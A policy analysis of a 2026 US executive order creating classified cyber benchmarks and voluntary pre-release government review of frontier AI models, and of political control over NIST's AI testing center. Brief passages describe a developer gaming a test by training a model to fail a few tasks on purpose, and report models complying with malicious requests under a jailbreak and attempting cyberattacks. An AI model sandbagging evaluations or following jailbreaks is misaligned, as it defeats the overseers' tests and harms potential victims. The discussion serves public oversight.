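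That section gave three officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's cyber abilities, and to determine the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to share such models with the government. The officials were the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency).

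A developer finishing a model that is very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and keep the model from leaking. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", which might include banks or power companies, to use the model before everyone else and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, not from the public release as news reports often suggest, so the public could wait longer.

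A developer can decline to take part. The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. It also doesn't specify what the government should do if it discovers something alarming during the 30 days. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to a request for access but no required safeguards.

The order sets no numerical threshold and names no test. It directs the officials to "maintain" the benchmarking process but sets no schedule for updating it and requires no public comment.

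### The role left to NIST

The order mentions NIST once, in requiring the three lead officials to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, on both the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework. They must also consult the White House chief of staff, acting through the National Cyber Director, and the President's science adviser.

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other Department of War officials. This second list includes neither NIST nor the Secretary of Commerce.

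It isn't entirely clear what the director determines. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) and the think tank IAPS took the sentence to mean that the director decides which models are covered. It could equally mean that the director sets the threshold, which is what the preceding words describe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concluded that the director does both. If the director only applies the threshold, NIST has a right to be heard on where it is set. If the director also sets it, NIST can advise on the tests but has no guaranteed part in the final choice. NIST cannot block a decision or publish its objections under either reading.

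The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, may have more influence than NIST does. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, named Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as one of three officials leading the work, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Commerce would then take part mainly through its cabinet secretary and only secondarily through NIST.

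There are good reasons to involve NSA, whose staff know how real attackers break into networks and are used to handling secrets. But NSA also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so a model that finds such flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. That is a reason to want someone else to check the threshold its director sets, even if the director might set it well.

### The canceled signing in May

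Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, wrote in its analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The White House had already invited top AI executives, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

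Sacks may not have been the only one to object. Tech Jack Solutions, citing CBS News and Axios, lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who reportedly lobbied Trump directly. Both run companies that develop AI models and could have been asked to submit them. The account is secondhand and the White House has not confirmed the calls, so it is weak evidence of what was said or whether it changed Trump's mind. While the order was stalled, The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described disagreements inside the administration too.

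Accounts of what changed also conflict. BGR calls the signed order "scaled-back", while Lennett calls the May draft "nearly identical" to it. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the original draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, and frontier labs reportedly wanted 14 days. The signed order has a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The accounts may differ because officials had dropped the mandatory version before May 21 and Lennett was comparing the signed order with a later draft.

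The drafts would settle this, but the White House has not released them. It holds a seven-page draft dated May 24, three days after the canceled signing, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Presidents don't normally publish drafts of their orders, but without them outsiders can't match a change in the text to a phone call, whereas readers of the AI RMF can match the words "abuse or misuse" to a comment from Berkeley.

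The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly briefed leading developers before the president signed the order, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### How voluntary the review is

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce restricted two models without using the new process. It told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Five senators described these events in an August letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards).

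The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 report that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

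The center, which is left-leaning, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Just Security points out that a real licensing requirement would need statutory authority, which the order doesn't invoke.

Commerce acted in June under export control law, before the voluntary framework existed, so the June events don't prove that a company would be punished for refusing a review. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate now knows that the government can take its best product off the market within hours, so "voluntary" offers less protection than the order suggests. The events also show that the threshold does little to restrain officials, who did not need to announce that a model had crossed any published line before restricting it.

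### The framework completed in August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Semafor reported the same day that the leading labs had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

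A later Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), supports this explanation. After companies sent back edits to the draft, the White House showed them the final version but did not let them scan or photograph it, so even the companies that attended were relying partly on memory.

Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed. In an August *Scoop* from Axios (2026), they said that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. In September, one source complained that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

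The framework excludes open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed this to three people familiar with the policy and noted that open models did not yet match the abilities of the top American models. The exemption also spares developers a review that their Chinese competitors wouldn't face.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. An open model too weak to help much with cyberattacks won't reach the threshold anyway, so the exemption only matters for an open model that does. Such a model arguably needs review more than a closed one with the same score, because its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it after release. There may be a better argument that reviewing open models would hurt competition more than it would help security, but the White House has not made that argument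 in public.

### What has come out since September

The framework does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over presidential power, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In a letter a week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish it. The groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions.

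In mid-September the government released 132 pages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, published the first page and joked that the secret framework had been revealed "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the identities of the trusted partners.

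The administration answered on October 30 by withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny, the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government says it can't release even part of the records.

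The government cited three Freedom of Information Act exemptions for the framework, covering classified national security information, information protected by another statute, and privileged discussions within the government. The claim that the framework contains classified information is a little surprising, because Axios had reported in August that the order did not designate it as classified, and an official defended keeping it private by saying that "unclassified" didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it. The administration may have classified some of it since, or may have left classified passages out of the company briefings. The claim about internal discussions also looks weak for a finished document that officials showed to outside companies, although a judge could disagree.

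### Secret tests and open drafts

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the tests could help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed hacking benchmarks could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. For example, a criminal group could use a list of the tasks that mark a model as dangerous to choose a model or train one.

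A developer that wants to avoid a review could also game a published test by deliberately scoring low. Suppose NSA uses 100 hacking tasks and covers any model that completes at least 60. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail a few of them and score 59, while keeping it just as useful to attackers on everything else.

These arguments are much stronger for some parts of the process than for others.

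| Part of the process | Risk of publishing it | Cost of keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | High: attackers and developers could train on them | Few experts can check whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Threshold | Moderate: a developer could aim just below it | Nobody outside can tell when it moves |
| Rules for government access | Low, apart from security details | Smaller companies don't know what they would be agreeing to |
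| Criteria for trusted partners | Low | Outsiders can't check for favoritism |

Publishing the threshold alone would reveal an obvious change, such as a move from 60 to 80 the week before a favored company's launch, but little else. Readers who can't see the tasks would learn almost nothing from a threshold of "60 out of 100", and NSA could effectively raise it by swapping in harder tasks.

The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This is sensible because developers can't fix problems they don't know about, but it also means the companies with the strongest motive to game the tests may learn more about them than independent experts do.

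Open drafts like those of AI 800-1 let outsiders find mistakes and compare a change with the comments requesting it. Three of the companies the August framework would cover sent edits to it, and nobody else can see what they asked for or got. The coalition's letter warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which the companies under review shape the rules in their own favor. There is no evidence yet that this happened, and the edits may well have improved the text, but outsiders have no way to find out.

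Secrecy may also discourage participation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Some people think the work should move out of the security agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led framework, argued that its governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). The five senators called for a public framework with clear standards, backed by statute. They also asked the administration whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could appeal a decision.

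Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed keeping the tests classified but having outsiders check them. The checking could be done by federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This seems like a good compromise, because it protects the tasks while opening the parts that need little protection. But the Department of Defense sponsors these centers, and the NSA is part of that department, so the centers would not be fully independent of the agency whose work they were checking.

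### Political control of a secret threshold

The President can change this threshold even more easily than he can change NIST's guidance. NSA's director works under the Secretary of War, who works under the President. The 2025 orders on guidance exempt national security functions, so they would probably not require White House review or an offsetting repeal. The President could have the threshold raised without the public notice that a change to a binding federal standard (FIPS) requires, and only officials and perhaps a few companies would know.

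Secrecy may protect the threshold from public campaigns, since campaigners can't attack a number they can't see. But it doesn't stop pressure from the White House or from companies with access to the White House, and the events of May suggest that private access can matter a good deal.

Courts and legislatures also can't make much use of a secret threshold. A jury can read the AI RMF and decide whether a company did less than it recommends, but it can't read a classified benchmark. Protect Democracy argued that California legislators had to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. The one advantage is that a federal official can't change the outcome of a Texas lawsuit by editing the threshold, because no Texas law can cite it.

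Companies' own thresholds are sometimes easier for the public to track. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. The public does not know whether Astra also reached the government's threshold.

Under the order, the company selling the model doesn't set the threshold, which is an important advantage over OpenAI's policy and AI 800-1. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous model is a sturdier foundation than Biden's 2023 order. That is a fair point if the benchmark works, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

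### Biological and chemical thresholds

The order's threshold covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The August framework reportedly refers to "national security risks" without defining them, so officials might use it to request a review of such a model anyway, but no biological or chemical test has been announced.

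Neither Biden's revoked 2023 order nor AI 800-1 set a limit on these abilities, and NIST can test for them without deciding what level is too dangerous. For now, developers mostly make that decision. California requires large developers to disclose their thresholds but doesn't set them. The Department of Commerce could try to restrict a dangerous model with export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but neither the developer nor the public would know in advance what test result would trigger them.

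## Control of NIST's AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, is one of the few federal offices that has tested advanced models for biological and chemical dangers and published some of its results. An administration can change the center's name, leadership and publishing without changing NIST's guidance. Officials have renamed the center twice since 2023. In 2026 it lost two directors in three months, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing some of its work.

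### Three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at an international AI safety summit in Britain, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo placed it inside NIST. Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, an unofficial wiki. Kelly came from Biden's White House staff, so the institute had close ties to the president from the start.

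| Name | Since | Who made the change | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Raimondo, under Biden | Develop safety tests and standards, and evaluate advanced models |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, under Trump | Serve as industry's main contact in government, and test commercial models for national security risks |
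| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | Unclear; the change followed Trump's order on terminology | No announced change |

NIST says Lutnick re-established the center in 2025. He complained at the time that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the change as a shift toward "innovation" over "safety".

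Much of the center's work continued under its new name. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick added comparisons of American and foreign models and a search for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones. He also wanted the center to oppose burdensome regulation abroad. The broader aim of making AI safe for society mostly disappeared from its stated mission.

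Raimondo and Lutnick could make these changes because no statute establishes the center. Neither had to ask Congress, publish a proposal or take comments. A future secretary could close it the same way, though the government would still have to spend the money Congress had set aside for the center on its intended purpose.

### Agreements, tests and reports

CAISI can't make a company hand over a model. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let its staff test major models before and after release. The staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, then report what they find to the developer, which decides whether to change the model or delay the launch. In late 2024 CAISI and its British counterpart published test results for one model from each company.

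CAISI's later public evaluations have mostly dealt with Chinese models, which anyone can download without an agreement. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Businesses could use that result to choose between the models, and researchers who doubted it could try to repeat the test.

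CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI that agencies are thinking of buying. The government can therefore use CAISI's tests even when a developer ignores them.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he was out within days. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

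The department's account was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a person in his first week is usually still onboarding. They do differ on who made the decision and why. The department did not explain what had changed since it picked him, which makes the Post's explanation more plausible, but that explanation comes from anonymous sources.

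The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and a Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure to Axios on July 20. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been at NIST for three weeks, then also became CAISI's acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

There is much better evidence of White House pressure in Burns's departure than in Fall's, but some critics treat the two as the same kind of event. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men, although he wrote earlier in the same letter that Fall had resigned.

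### What CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order that assigned the cyber threshold to a classified process, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal did not name its sources, and the instruction is not public.

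The Associated Press went further on November 8 with the overly broad claim that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14. CAISI and the British institute also published a joint assessment of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. CAISI released advice on dangerous incidents during AI training in the autumn, and it is taking comments on its draft about measuring uplift until February 22, 2027.

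All three model assessments since June concern Chinese products. This isn't strong evidence that officials stopped only reports on American models under the instruction, because CAISI was already publishing mostly about Chinese models before June.

Khanna raised a different omission, citing reporting that CAISI had left the subject of Communist Party talking points out of its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had asked the center to study that subject and, "as appropriate", publish its findings. If the reporting is right, the center stopped releasing findings that the administration had asked for, and it could do so without breaking any rule because the plan left publication to its discretion.

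The silence probably harms outsiders most when a result would be inconvenient for the United States. Suppose CAISI finds that one American model and one Chinese model both raise novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 15 percentage points, but publishes only the Chinese result. Every number in the report would be correct, but a reader would conclude that the danger comes from China. There is no evidence that CAISI has done this, but nobody outside the government could easily tell if it had.

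A pause could also have ordinary reasons. Once the government decided to classify its cyber tests, it needed to check that CAISI's reports would not reveal the tasks or methods. That would justify a short delay or some deletions, especially for hacking. It is a weaker reason to hold back a whole report, and it doesn't explain why a finding about political censorship would be sensitive.

### Questions from Congress

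A Republican senator wrote to the White House in June, before the August date that the Associated Press gave for Congress's questions. Budd (2026) asked the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He praised NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure. He argued that public results help American researchers and companies, including companies that want to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

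Khanna's letter of August 13 was more hostile. He asked the department for the specific justification for each director's departure, the reported block on assessments and the reported removal of documents about CAISI's agreements with technology companies, and gave it until September 1 to reply. He also asked how the government would deal with new Chinese models while the center had no permanent director, noting that the joint assessment had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

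These letters put pressure on the administration, especially because they came from both parties. But a letter from one member of Congress has no legal force. Officials can answer vaguely or not at all unless a committee issues a subpoena or Congress attaches conditions to CAISI's budget. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### An "independent division"

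CAISI is an office within NIST, so the Secretary of Commerce and the President control it as they control the rest of NIST. It has no board, and its director has no fixed term. The Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but it is not independent in law. People who call it independent may mean that it is independent of the companies whose models it tests, at least in the sense that they don't own it.

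The same story reported that officials at the center had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House". It attributed this to two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story did not identify the office or say who had made the request. It also did not establish whether "report" meant, for example, giving a weekly briefing or getting approval for every finding.

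The President already has authority over everyone in CAISI's chain of command, so the arrangement would give the White House little new legal power. It would, however, make decisions harder for others to trace. If Lutnick tells Raman in writing to withhold a report, Congress can ask for the document and question both men about it. Raman is also required by law to keep two committees informed of NIST's work. If a White House aide instead phones a scientist and suggests that a report needs more thought, there may be no document for Congress to request.

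Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". The evidence so far concerns muting. Nobody has produced a CAISI finding that officials altered, and NIST's scientific integrity rules are supposed to prevent such alterations.

### The case for being close to the White House

Others argued in ABC News that a closer connection could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as its first budget in 2024. The Associated Press put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million.

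The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work the Action Plan assigned it. IFP put the center's operating budget at $15 million, which may include money beyond the direct appropriation. Both the budget and the appropriation are less than a fifth of what IFP thinks CAISI needs.

The White House has shown some sympathy for CAISI. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A president's aides can also get a testing center invited to meetings and persuade companies to respond to it. Without their attention, a center could do excellent science and still have no influence on whether a dangerous model is released.

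This is a reasonable argument, but events in 2026 give it little support. Burns lost his job, reportedly because of White House attention. The June order left NIST with only an advisory role on the cyber threshold. Congress, not the White House, decides how much money CAISI gets. More money doesn't have to come with informal supervision, because the administration could publicly support a larger budget and leave the center's results to its scientists.

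In its statement to the Associated Press, the White House said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. If those bodies become the main sources of advice on AI danger, CAISI could end up close to the White House but with little to do.

### A new name by the next day

The White House posted *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order on replacing the term "artificial intelligence", at 5:17 p.m. Washington time on September 29. NIST's main page on the subject carried the new name by 3:49 p.m. the next day, according to the page's time stamp, so NIST made the change within about 22 and a half hours.

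Trump had suggested the change at the United Nations the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and the order cites no other consultation.

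The page shows how quickly NIST can make a change that requires no experiment and no other agency's agreement. Changing a number on a web page takes no longer than changing a title, so if NIST's only record of a capability threshold were a line on its website, it could probably change that in a day too. But changing the test results behind the threshold on request would mean falsifying them and relying on colleagues to keep quiet.

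The order could not change the law. Congress defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The order adopts that definition for its new term, "super intelligence," as Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains. The new term therefore arguably covers even an email spam filter.

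Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording. NIST still has a statutory duty to maintain a framework for trustworthy "artificial intelligence", even if its website uses a different term. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress, including possible changes to the statutory one. The definition could matter much more than the name, because one limited to very capable systems might leave ordinary hiring or lending software outside some federal AI laws if Congress passed it.

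Wiley, a law firm, also warns that federal terminology could diverge from the terms used in state laws, international standards and companies' own policies. For a company that uses all three, a difference in wording is mainly a nuisance, but it becomes a legal problem if the federal meaning changes too.

### The industry accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump met technology executives at the White House and announced an accord with them. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the accord as separate from the order, and *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it concerns safety controls for frontier models. Trump posted two pages with his signature and those of six technology leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon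 Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

The Vice President presented the event as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By November 8, the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were policing themselves.

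CAISI would be an obvious choice for that job because it already has agreements with developers and knows how to test safeguards. Without such a check, the accord depends on the companies' own reports and on journalists. The FTC could treat a broken promise as deception, but only if the promise is specific enough to be broken and the agency is willing to sue over a pact the President signed.

### Writing the center into law

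Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to write CAISI into law. His plan follows a recommendation from a bipartisan House task force that he co-led in the previous Congress, according to MeriTalk. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee unanimously approved his AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, 2026. The bill would still need to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the President, and it does not appear to have become law.

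The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The center would test models under voluntary agreements and evaluate foreign ones, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would have no power to regulate. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, and the center would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

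One provision comes close to a public capability threshold. It would require NIST to publish, within 180 days, a definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system" that identifies the characteristics and abilities with implications for national or economic security. NIST would coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA. Covered systems would face no new obligations. NIST could keep the definition vague, but the public could read it and notice when it changed, unlike the classified threshold for cyber abilities.

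The bill would have prevented few of the events of 2026.

| Event | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|
| Renaming the center | Fixed its name in statute |
| Dismissing Burns within days | Nothing; the director would have no protection from removal |
| Leaving the post without a permanent director | Set a three-month deadline for the first appointment, but none for replacements |
| Pausing reports | Nothing; the director "may" publish evaluations |
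| Reporting to a White House office | Let the director send assessments directly to two of them |
| Closing the center | Required the department to keep it for five years |

The provision on sending assessments to the White House has an important advantage over the informal arrangement because Congress would know about the channel. The director could go directly to the National Security Council and the science office, and could warn the White House if someone in the Commerce Department held back a finding. The provision does not let the White House edit what it receives.

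The bill's publication rules are weaker. They would make publication optional and bar the center from releasing information that a developer had shared for a test unless the developer agreed. Companies would probably share less without a promise like this, but the ban could also cover test results that reveal something about a model's design, so a developer might be able to block the most important parts of a report. Publications would go through NIST's internal review "as determined practicable and appropriate", so the review could be skipped.

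Obernolte proposed raising the authorization from $20 million, which he called "insufficient", to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorize. A broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would authorize the full $100 million, Transformer reports, but it would also override many state AI laws, which most Democrats opposed. Congress would still have to appropriate any authorized money separately.

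### Could Congress protect the director?

Congress could add a sentence allowing the Secretary to dismiss CAISI's director only for neglect of duty or misconduct. Past employment at Anthropic would then not be grounds for dismissal. Whether the Constitution permits such a rule depends on what kind of official the director is.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect the FTC's commissioners from being removed without cause. Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 over policy differences, and *Trump v. Slaughter* brought that precedent back to the Court. The more freely a president can remove commissioners, the harder it is to defend similar protection for NIST's director, whom the president also appoints with the Senate's consent.

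CAISI's director has a better claim to protection from dismissal. The Secretary would appoint the director, and the job carries no power to sue companies or write rules. The Court has treated such "inferior officers" separately since *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which upheld limits on dismissing a naval engineer. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it accepted protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it described the exception narrowly, as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A decision about FTC commissioners doesn't automatically remove that exception, though it may make judges less willing to extend it.

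A director who only ran tests and reported the results would fit the exception fairly well. If the director also defined which systems are "covered", that would be closer to making policy, and the administration could argue that the President must be able to remove the director. Congress could avoid this problem by protecting the official who measures a model's abilities from removal and letting someone the President can dismiss set the threshold. It could not safely protect NIST's director as well, because in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) the Court rejected two layers of removal protection between the President and an officer.

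Protecting CAISI's director from removal would not have kept the center publishing reports in June. NIST's functions belong to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order even a protected director to withhold a report and perhaps treat a refusal as misconduct. Congress would protect publication better by requiring the center to release its results, with classified details removed, within, say, 60 days of finishing a test and to explain any longer delay to the two committees that oversee NIST.

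## Scientific integrity rules and the 2019 hurricane forecast dispute

If an official told a NIST scientist to change a test result, the scientist could object under the government's scientific integrity rules, which forbid falsifying research. Some versions also forbid suppressing research for political reasons. The best-documented test of these rules inside the Department of Commerce came in September 2019, when the department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publicly sided with the President against its own forecasters in a dispute over a hurricane forecast.

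### From a tweet to an unsigned statement

On the morning of September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the Bahamas, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Twenty minutes later, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham tweeted that Alabama would "NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA's September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) found no evidence that the forecasters had seen Trump's tweet. They were answering worried residents, and four of the six phone calls they received that morning came before he posted it.

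On September 4, Trump displayed a NOAA forecast map that someone had altered with a marker. The next evening Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the weather service appeared to have "intentionally contradicted the president", who wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both". Ross was traveling in Greece and gave the task to his chief of staff, Michael Walsh, who began texting NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, at about 1 a.m. Washington time.

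Jacobs and NOAA's communications director, Julie Roberts, spent September 6 at Commerce headquarters with the department's political staff. David Dewhirst, a department lawyer, typed the statement on his iPad and did not save earlier versions. Jacobs testified that the first draft he saw was scientifically wrong and that he worked to make it accurate. He and Roberts recalled objecting to the criticism of the Birmingham office and being overruled, but Ross, Walsh and Dewhirst recalled no objection. Without those earlier versions, the inspector general could not reconcile the accounts.

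NOAA published the statement unsigned that afternoon. In it, NOAA said that its forecasts had shown that tropical-storm-force winds "could impact Alabama", and that the Birmingham tweet "spoke in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities.

This was technically true. NOAA's map from the morning of September 1 gave a small part of Alabama a 5% to 10% chance of winds above 39 miles per hour. But the Birmingham office normally issues a watch when the probability reaches about 30% to 40%, and a warning when it reaches 50% to 60%. The forecasters also knew that the probabilities were falling, and the state had ended its regular storm briefings the day before. Yet in its statement, NOAA treated any chance above zero as proof that the forecasters had made a mistake.

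The inspector general found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire Jacobs, but thought it reasonable for him to infer that his job was at risk. Jacobs had considered resigning or refusing, but decided to stay and soften the text because he expected the department to issue a harsher statement without him. A NIST director whom the White House asked to "clarify" an AI test result could easily reason the same way.

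### Two violations and no punishment

NOAA received four complaints under its scientific integrity policy and hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments, to investigate. According to the resulting *Independent Assessment of Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, the academy's panel had to decide whether a violation was more likely than not, and whether those involved had acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

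The panel cleared NOAA of improperly restricting its scientists' contact with the media. It found that Jacobs and Roberts had violated the policy twice, first by failing to involve the Birmingham office and again by helping to develop and issue the statement. Volz (2020) accepted all the panel's findings in NOAA's *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*. CNN (2020) reported that Jacobs and Roberts both denied violating the policy.

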